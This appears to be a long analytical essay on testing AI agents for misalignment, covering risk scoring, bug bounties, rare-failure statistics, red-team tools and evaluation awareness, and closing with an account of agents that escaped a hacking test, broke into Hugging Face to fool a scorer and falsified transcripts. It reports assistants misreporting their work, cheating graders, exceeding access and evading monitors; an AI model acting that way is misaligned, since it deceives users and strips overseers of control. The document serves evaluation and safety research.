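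If the tester decides that the false report causes no loss of integrity, the CVSS score is 0 but the final score is still 4.9, or Medium. With the same settings, every finding about this assistant would score at least 4.9, however trivial. The threat multiplier also assumes there is an exploit. A tester who sees no exploit in the false report might choose 0.5, which lowers the score from 7.6 to 6.5 and the severity from High to Medium.

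None of the ten factors measures how often the assistant misreports its work. The closest is non-determinism, but it can give an assistant that always misreports its failures a lower severity score than one that does so only sometimes. If the assistant misreported every failure in the same way, a tester could justify a 0 for non-determinism, and the score would fall from 7.6 to 7.1.

Eight of the ten scenarios that OWASP works through describe an attack. In the ninth, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them. Nobody attacks it, yet OWASP justifies one of the values by the privileges that "the attacker" would need. In the tenth, a development flaw leaves gaps in agents' logs. OWASP gives this flaw the same CVSS values as the more generous reading of the false report, so the method can score faults that no one provoked if someone thinks to enter them. OWASP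 also describes a trading agent that misunderstands an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores orders to stop.

The new score is most useful when the CVSS score is low and the uplift is large. In one scenario, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP takes this to mean that the company should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw would achieve little. Such limits, like the tighter permissions in OWASP's ranked list, would contain many kinds of misalignment but not the false report.

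Under OWASP's scoring, seven of its ten scenarios are Critical and three are High, while only three are Critical under CVSS. OWASP tells companies to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a company with all ten findings would know to fix the seven Critical ones first but have no guidance on their order. OWASP is developing decision trees to help companies set that order.

### What bug bounties pay for

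Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. The most serious category covers "attacks that modify the state of the victim's account or data", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Rewards in this category reach $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. The programme also covers data leaks and theft of a model's parameters. It excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Prompt injections qualify if the victim cannot see them and they change the victim's account, according to heise online's *Google*, so SecurityWeek is too broad in listing prompt injection among the exclusions.

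The scammer's email would therefore earn a reward, but the false report probably would not. Google's previous rules, in a copy from March 2025, excluded "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session". The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* gave jailbreaks and hallucinations as examples of such content. A user who submitted the false report would have had trouble showing that the exclusion didn't cover it.

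OpenAI has gone further towards paying for reports of misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time. It also covers any other "potentially harmful action" by an agent, if the report shows "plausible and material harm". The second category doesn't mention an attacker, so an agent that deleted a user's files unprompted could qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the programme as also covering agents that exceed their permission limits or mislead the user. The forty invitations might fit that description but fail the requirement of material harm.

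Reports of users gaining access beyond their permissions go to OpenAI's older security bounty, though staff can move reports between that programme and the public safety bounty. The public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI has a private programme for biology jailbreaks, which it made permanent on 9 July. That programme offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a whole set of safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

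Anthropic's public bounty, in a copy from June 2026, covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". It excludes "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations", which Anthropic asks people to report by email to a dedicated address. A separate programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays for universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers guarding its models. The top reward is $35,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay.

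Microsoft's bounty rules, in a copy from December 2024, excluded prompt injections whose results are "shown only to the attacker" and hallucinations in which a model only appears to run code or leak its instructions. Researchers could submit flaws in online services related to Copilot to a separate bounty for Microsoft 365. The rules may have changed since then, as Google's and OpenAI's have.

Among attacks on models, OpenAI and Anthropic offer their highest rewards for extracting dangerous biological information, which is a risk to the public more than to the product's users. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety programme for agents pays at most $7,500. Bounties at these two companies have therefore not drawn attention away from dangerous capabilities, though they pay for breaking safeguards and not for measuring what a model can do. The biological rewards also require an attack, and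 only OpenAI's agent programme clearly pays for reports of an agent misbehaving on its own initiative.

### Where the other reports go

The companies have good reasons for some of these exclusions. Staff running a bounty have to be able to confirm that a flaw exists and identify who reported it first. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 rules that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and there may be an unlimited number of them.

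The argument about the user's own session is strong when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude, but weak for the false report, which harms the person who made an honest request and twenty others who never used the product. The argument about duplicates is stronger. If a thousand users each submit a case of the AI falsely reporting on a failed task, they may all have found the same tendency, and the company could hardly pay each of them.

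Strict standards have also become more necessary because AI tools now produce so many vulnerability reports. ThaiCERT notes that the Internet Bug Bounty has paused submissions for this reason. But the Effective Altruism Forum essay objects to OpenAI's 50% threshold because a terrorist would need a jailbreak to work only once. The objection also applies to the scammer, who can send the same email to a thousand companies and profit if it works at ten. The threshold is a reasonable way to limit the work of checking reports, but a poor measure of danger.

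An exclusion would matter less if the report reached the right people by another route, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have such routes. Google directs concerns about content to the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025) that this function records the model version and the context, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. For a misaligned tendency, this feedback could be more useful than a bounty, which might reward a quick patch. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives users an address for reporting safety issues, and OpenAI's 2024 rules linked to a form for reporting model behaviour.

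It is harder to tell whether anyone uses these routes. The Effective Altruism Forum essay counted six rewarded reports in OpenAI's safety programme, which it dates to July 2025, with an average recent payment of $250. Its author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is reluctant to pay. The number of paid reports doesn't show how many people submitted reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn report that Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues, but they give no figure for reports made through the feedback function or for the fixes that followed.

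The alternative routes also offer less to the person reporting. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised people who reported security flaws a prompt first response, a timely fix and public credit. For research on model behaviour, it promised legal protection and only an occasional reward for academic work. A user who fills in a feedback form may never learn whether anyone read it.

Product-security framing can also leave gaps in public records. Security researchers list known software flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE, and OpenAI can assign entries for its own products. Its policy of 20 November (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, and directs them to "dedicated channels". The exclusion makes sense for a catalogue of software flaws, but behaviour that never enters public databases also counts for less in OWASP's ranking, which draws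 on those databases.

OpenAI's biology programme suggests how a bounty could handle behaviour that is difficult to judge. The company sets a fixed challenge in advance, so both sides know what counts as success. For deception, it could publish a set of office tasks with known failures and pay for any ordinary request that makes the assistant misreport those failures in, say, ten runs out of fifty. It would be difficult to keep the requests ordinary, because researchers would have an incentive to word them so that the assistant lied, and the company would end up paying for attacks again. The company could prevent this by writing all the requests itself, but it would then no longer need outside researchers.

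## Attack success rates and behaviour nobody provoked

A bounty hunter needs only one working attack. If the company can repeat it, the flaw exists, and it matters little that the hunter's first 300 attempts failed. The false report about the forty invitations proves that the assistant can misreport its work, but the company also needs to know whether it does so in one session out of ten or one in a million. To find out, testers have to count the failures in a sample of sessions that resembles the assistant's ordinary work.

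Red teams also report an attack success rate, which is easy to mistake for a measure of how often a product fails. The same arithmetic applies to both rates, but it is much more favourable to people looking for attacks.

### How many tries a test needs

Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which gives:

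Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and one that works 1% of the time still has a 63% chance. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many attempts a real attacker could make.

If an assistant does something harmful without being provoked once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 500 sessions has a 4.9% chance of catching it. Testers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. At the same rate, a product with a million sessions a day would produce about 100 cases a day.

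| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 500 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance | Cases a day in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 50 | Over 99.9% | 149 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | About 3 million | 1 |

Testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.) After 500 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily sessions. Microsoft's team ran each prompt in its image test 50 times, and 50 clean runs would leave room for a rate of 6%.

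These figures assume that the sessions are independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the testers give the assistant 25 office tasks and run each one 20 times. If its honesty depends entirely on the task, they have 25 independent observations, not 500, and the limit rises from 0.6% to about 12%. Running more sessions won't help if the test leaves out the circumstances that cause the failure. For example, an assistant connected to a mock mail server that accepts every message could complete 30,000 sessions without a false report about rejected invitations, because the server never rejects one.

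Attack success rates have a similar problem, because an average of 5% could mean that an attack works once in twenty tries on every target, or every time on 5% of targets and never on the rest. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by retrying the attack on a resistant target.

Grading errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an automated grader catches every false report but wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000. In a million sessions with 100 false reports, it would flag about 1,100 sessions, and only one in eleven would be a real case. Graders can also miss real cases. The AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect models cheating on its evaluations, refined it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. The institute found cheating attempts in every model it tested, but treats its rates as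 lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible hacking task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

### Why attacks are a poor guide to ordinary use

The attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers choose. If five out of 100 attacks work, the rate is 5%. If the testers then drop 50 of the failed attacks as too weak, the rate becomes 10%, although the model hasn't changed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated red teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. This method concentrates on prompts that produce failures, so it can show where and how a model fails but not how likely those failures are.

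Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared the two approaches in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by forecasting whether each new model in the GPT-5 series would misbehave more or less than the previous one. They based one set of forecasts on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and another on a uniform sample of ordinary conversations. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the ordinary conversations got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the Challenging Prompts.

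The difficult prompts were not a full red-team exercise, and the comparison covered only one company's models. The comparison is still good evidence that a developer can improve its results on hard cases without learning much about what most users will see. The difficult prompts remain useful for testing how models behave under pressure, and Williams and colleagues recommend keeping them for this.

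Microsoft's red team also separates its work from measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks can only measure kinds of harm that someone has already defined, whereas a red team explores unfamiliar ones and helps build new tests for them. Under this division of labour, a red team that finds one example of an assistant lying doesn't need to say how often it lies, as long as someone else measures that.

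### Forecasting from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation. It starts with conversations from a model already in use, after software has removed identifying information. Each conversation stops at a user's message, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. After the release, the developer grades real conversations in the same way to see how accurate the simulation's forecast was.

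The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about the use of tools, which resembles the case of the forty invitations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, in 11 of 20 categories the method was more accurate than simply forecasting no change, but it was no more accurate overall, partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories.

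Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for a kind of deception that nobody had provoked. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Even at the real rate, a test of 500 replies would have had only a 16% chance of containing any cases. The behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found in a later analysis that their audit would have caught it before that model's release.

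Agents are harder to simulate because they act on the world. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the agent's tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

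The original session matters partly because it contains the tools' failures. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment.

Outside red teams seldom have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, on each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. This result is weak, but an independent tester could get it without the developer's cooperation, at least for chatbots.

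Old conversations also cannot show what a model will do with abilities its predecessor lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that emerged when staff used a model built for very long tasks, and that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even a million simulated conversations are too few to reliably reveal some risks. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has a less than 10% chance of including it. Several research groups are working on ways to estimate such rates from far fewer tries.

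An ordinary test records whether a model gave a harmful answer to a question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates the probability that it would give one, even if that probability is tiny. The riskiest questions matter most, and the highest probabilities rise as more questions are tested. Researchers can measure that rise from the riskiest 1% of questions to the riskiest 0.1%, then extend the trend to the riskiest 0.001%, which would be expected to come up in about 100,000 queries to a product. In one set of tests, they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000. For misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of questions, so the method still needs a realistic sample.

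Another approach comes from engineers who estimate how often structures or machines fail. It breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Eshra and colleagues apply it to language models in a system called RARETRAP:

1. Generate a set of random prompts and score how extreme the model's answer to each one is.
2. Keep the most extreme tenth.
3. Vary those prompts, keeping only variations whose answers are at least as extreme, until the set is full again.
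4. Repeat until enough answers reach the level of interest.

If three rounds each keep the worst tenth of the answers, and a tenth of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Each round may need only a few hundred answers, whereas direct sampling would need tens of thousands. Like an attacker, the testers search for ever worse answers, but they also track how unusual each step is, which gives them a probability as well as an example.

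Eshra and colleagues tried RARETRAP on ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 answers. They looked for excessively long answers and, on the open models, pointless repetition. Both waste computing power and are easy to score by degree. A false report is harder to score. Testers could count how many rejected invitations the assistant conceals, which would give the search intermediate scores to improve on. But if the assistant is either completely honest or completely dishonest, there are no such scores to guide the search.

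The prompts are also unlike anything a user would type, since RARETRAP builds them from random points in another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as forecasts of behaviour in use. The probabilities varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

Other estimators work inside the model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods can return an estimate of zero for something that does happen, or consistently overestimate or underestimate. Their method searches the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. On small models, it often beat the strongest rival when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. Methods that tend to overestimate did better when the penalties were unequal.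 A company deciding whether an agent is safe to release might well prefer a method that overestimates the risk, but these results come from models much smaller than the ones companies sell. The method also requires access to the activations, which the buyer of a finished product doesn't have.

### Looking for likely failures

Attackers' search methods can help testers find misalignment if the testers change the search objective. In a jailbreak search, any input that works counts as a success, even gibberish. Testers worried about ordinary use need to search for failures that could plausibly happen to a customer.

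*PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of search, tests methods for efficiently producing probable transcripts in which a given model shows a given behaviour. It scores each method on how many model calls it needs, how realistic its transcripts are, how many different forms of the behaviour it covers, how often it produces the behaviour, and how much each transcript costs. In the results so far, no training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline that samples the model repeatedly, keeps the transcripts that show the behaviour, and trains a copy of the model to produce more like them.

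This baseline still has to find the first examples by brute force, which takes an average of 10,000 sessions per example for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. The benchmark also defines behaviours by patterns in the text, such as swearing or switching languages, and no such pattern would reveal the false report about the invitations. Attackers' methods are a promising way to look for misalignment, but researchers have not yet turned them into a finished test.

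### What the common tools look for

Many red teams will start with existing software. Three open-source tools, Promptfoo, garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, were built by people who test for attacks, and their ready-made tests mostly cover attacks too.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories: security, trust and safety, brand protection, legal compliance, ready-made datasets and custom tests. Each plugin generates "malicious payloads targeting specific weaknesses". One of them, described in Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities*, invents earlier turns of a conversation to trick a model into producing restricted content. No category is named after deception or loss of control. Promptfoo places hallucinations and misinformation under brand protection, so a tester who reported the false message about the invitations there would be recording it as a threat to the company's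 reputation. The company might still fix the problem, but its brand team would have little reason to check what else the assistant misreports.

garak, a scanner for weaknesses in language models, organises its tests into families of "probes". By October 2026 it had reached a pre-release of version 0.17.2, according to NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak*. The table counts the families that garak's package description names in five classes of risk. It counts each family once, however many prompts the family contains, and leaves out garak's tests for prompt injection.

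| Class of risk | Probe families | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | leakreplay, divergence, propile, sysprompt_extraction | 4 |
| Harmful content | realtoxicityprompts, lmrc, donotanswer, malwaregen | 4 |
| Misinformation and hallucination | misleading, snowball, packagehallucination | 3 |
| Attacks on downstream systems | web_injection, exploitation, ansiescape | 3 |
| Agents and multimodal | agent_breaker, visual_jailbreak, audio | 3 |

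None of the 17 names refers to an agent that misreports its own work or resists an order to stop. One family, malwaregen, concerns a dangerous capability. Even packagehallucination has a security rationale, because if a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name. A tester can also tell garak to run only the probes with a particular OWASP label, but that test will omit any risk missing from OWASP's list.

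The 17 families and 157 plugins are not comparable, since a family can contain many tests. PyRIT's coverage is even harder to count because PyRIT is a programming framework that Microsoft's testers use to extend their own judgement, and its coverage depends on what they build with it. A team could use it to send the assistant an ordinary request 500 times. Promptfoo has a category for custom plugins, so a team could add a similar test there. The default tests limit coverage more than the software does, but a team with two weeks will probably rely on the defaults.

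Gupta and colleagues published Bloom in 2025. According to Eshra and colleagues, it starts with a behaviour that the tester specifies, generates scenarios in which that behaviour might appear, and measures how often it appears and how severe it is. A tester could specify "reports failed work as finished" without inventing an attacker. The resulting rate applies only to the scenarios that Bloom generated, and Eshra and colleagues include Bloom among the methods that cannot measure very rare behaviour.

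### Models that recognise a test

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty in an estimate, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests.

Security researchers have long had this problem with malware. Some of it looks for signs that it is on an analyst's test machine, such as software that imitates a computer, and stays dormant if it finds any. Analysts respond by making the machine look like one that somebody uses, and they can also search the program's code for the check. A language model can recognise a test without anyone programming it to, so there is no such line of code to find. OpenAI found that training meant to improve capabilities led its models, from o3 onwards, to reason more about whether and how they were being tested. It reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

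Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, as reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article. The institute published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

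The 96% figure shows that testers cannot assume this model takes their scenarios to be real. It doesn't show whether the model concluded each time that it was being tested, whether it behaved better as a result, or how often it considers the same possibility during real work. A model that constantly considered whether it was being tested, but acted the same regardless, would score close to 100% and still give trustworthy results.

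cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this distinction the basis of a complaint. Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 appears to treat an audit as a test and act on that belief, but gives little or no estimate of how much its behaviour changes or in which direction. Without that, readers cannot tell how far to discount the company's other results.

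Testers can measure the effect by running the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, also on LessWrong, did this with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. A red team that used only the version with the added sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

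peralice calls the work tentative. It took a couple of days and tested a single clue in one environment, chosen because that clue had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. But peralice also noticed a second problem. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of these traps that some of the grader's accusations looked like mistakes. On closer reading, the model had claimed that its solutions used different numbers from the ones in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but hadn't been designed as a trap. Like the assistant's message about the invitations, its account of its own work was plausible enough to mislead a quick reader.

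Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's investigation of the hacking test in which an agent attacked real people. The investigators reran the situation in simulation. The model, Claude Mythos 5, frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that the attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismisses such behaviour because the model believed it was in a test is relying on the model to recognise when it is in real use.

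Realistic material makes tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records in each group of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", often revealed which records were tests. For replies in simulated deployments, all three of the team's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Before relying on its own scenarios, a red team could mix them with real sessions and ask the model to pick out the tests.

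## How the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 were classified and fixed

When a test turns up something alarming, someone has to decide what kind of problem it is. Security teams start with triage, in which the person on call responds to an alert from a monitoring tool by working out what set it off and how urgent it is. The team then cuts off the intruder's access, repairs the flaw, reports it to the vendor if it is in someone else's software, and lets normal work resume. Many teams also review the incident afterwards, mostly to find out how the intruder got in. They seldom need to ask why the intruder did it, because most intruders are after money or secrets.

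In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff followed this routine when the company's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had left their test environment during an internal run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

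### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, which give the dates of the main decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
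| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | The server had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws, rebuilt the server and reported one flaw to its vendor |
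| 7 July | No new alert | They resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board, which OpenAI did not detect at the time | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

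Most of the work on 5 and 6 July was competent by the standards of the routine. The team found the flaw, closed it and told the vendor within about a day. But the agents needed only one more flaw, and they found it within about a day of resuming work. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

### A compromised server or a misaligned model

This OpenAI incident is the clearest public case of misclassification. By early July, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents kept looking for ways around their restrictions and shared what they found, but the staff handled the incident as a compromised server. OpenAI now says the "broader containment and alignment implications" were "not yet understood" at the time.

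The repair matched that diagnosis. It removed credentials and blocked flaws, and it cleared the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. It did not address the model's tendency to look for another way out, which OpenAI later traced to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents that set up the second message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use.

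OpenAI tested this repair by accident when it restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again.

If the responders had believed the model itself was prone to escape, they might have made a different decision. They would have had a reason to keep it out of hacking tests until somebody had examined its training, or at least to monitor its reasoning while it worked.

OpenAI's staff may not have been thinking too much like a security team. The responders found an unauthorised administrator account and changes to the server's configuration. If a person had done this, a security team would have tried to identify them and would have been unlikely to let them back onto the network two days later. OpenAI's staff may have thought of the agents as test equipment that had damaged a server. Treating them as disloyal insiders could have led to a better decision.

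This kind of behaviour was already known. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI was one of four companies that gave METR models and private information for the report, so some people at OpenAI must have known that agents could do such things, whether or not the on-call staff did.

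### What the wrong label does not explain

Security monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI also had monitors that looked for signs of misalignment in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. The company had used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but was not running them on the ExploitGym tests, so they raised no alerts there. Without its security tools, OpenAI would probably have discovered the problem even later.

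OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because for its investigation the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. Without those improvements, a monitor might have missed the early signs.

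Framing could explain why the monitors were off. The tests were meant to measure hacking ability, so the staff running them had little reason to look at anything except the score. But reading the reasoning of thousands of agents costs money, and OpenAI may have put the monitors elsewhere first. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents at several organisations had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". On this view, the companies failed to follow an ordinary security rule, and a stricter security culture would have helped.

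Poor communication between teams also played a part. One team saw the message board in late May, and the responders on 27 June also saw it, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about it. Labelling a report correctly doesn't help if the report never reaches the person who decides whether to restart a test. The label may have contributed to the poor communication, since a team that sees something odd in a training run might not think to tell the security department. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much each problem mattered.

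The test was also faulty. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have treated the incident as a problem of test design and removed the impossible tasks. The next run would have had fewer problems, but agents also encounter impossible tasks in ordinary work, such as delivering an invitation through a server that rejects it.

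OpenAI is the only source for most of what its staff knew and decided. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), deals mainly with the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and does not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, readers cannot tell how clearly the agents' instructions set the limits of the task.

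### From the July announcement to the August report

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, appeared under the heading "Security". OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and listed five actions. Four were stricter controls on its infrastructure, a forensic investigation with Hugging Face, disclosure of the flaw to the vendor, and access to OpenAI's models for Hugging Face to use in defence. The fifth was stronger protection for future training and tests, and OpenAI mentioned a need to improve the models' alignment only under this item. Some outside safety experts argued that the models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

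METR and Redwood found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This motive is more troubling than the one OpenAI had assumed in July, which was to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify answers they had obtained by cheating. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

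The agents' attempts to hide how they got their answers make this more than a containment failure. Better isolation would stop agents from breaking out of a test environment to steal answers, but they would still have a reason to try to deceive their testers in a perfectly sealed one. METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI found many attempts to fool automated graders but little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. The concealment was also pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

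The August report has separate chapters on lessons for security and for alignment. The security chapter is mostly about future attacks by people. It predicts that criminals and other hostile groups will use teams of agents like these, and recommends several independent layers of defence so that no single failure is enough for an attack to succeed. The alignment chapter covers why OpenAI's own agents behaved as they did. It discusses cheating for rewards, persistence on impossible tasks and communication between agents that were supposed to work alone. It also describes how the safeguards on OpenAI's products would have flagged what the agents were doing.

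The comparison is a little unfair to the July announcement, which OpenAI published two days after the alert that exposed the agents. Companies in that position need to stop the damage and warn others, and explaining the models' behaviour takes longer. By 29 July OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood. The delay between 27 June and 19 July was more serious, because staff had already traced suspicious activity to an evaluation and the company kept running it.

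The changes OpenAI announced in August go well beyond repairs to its network:

- Chain-of-thought monitoring is now compulsory in all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- The most severe alerts go to staff around the clock. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
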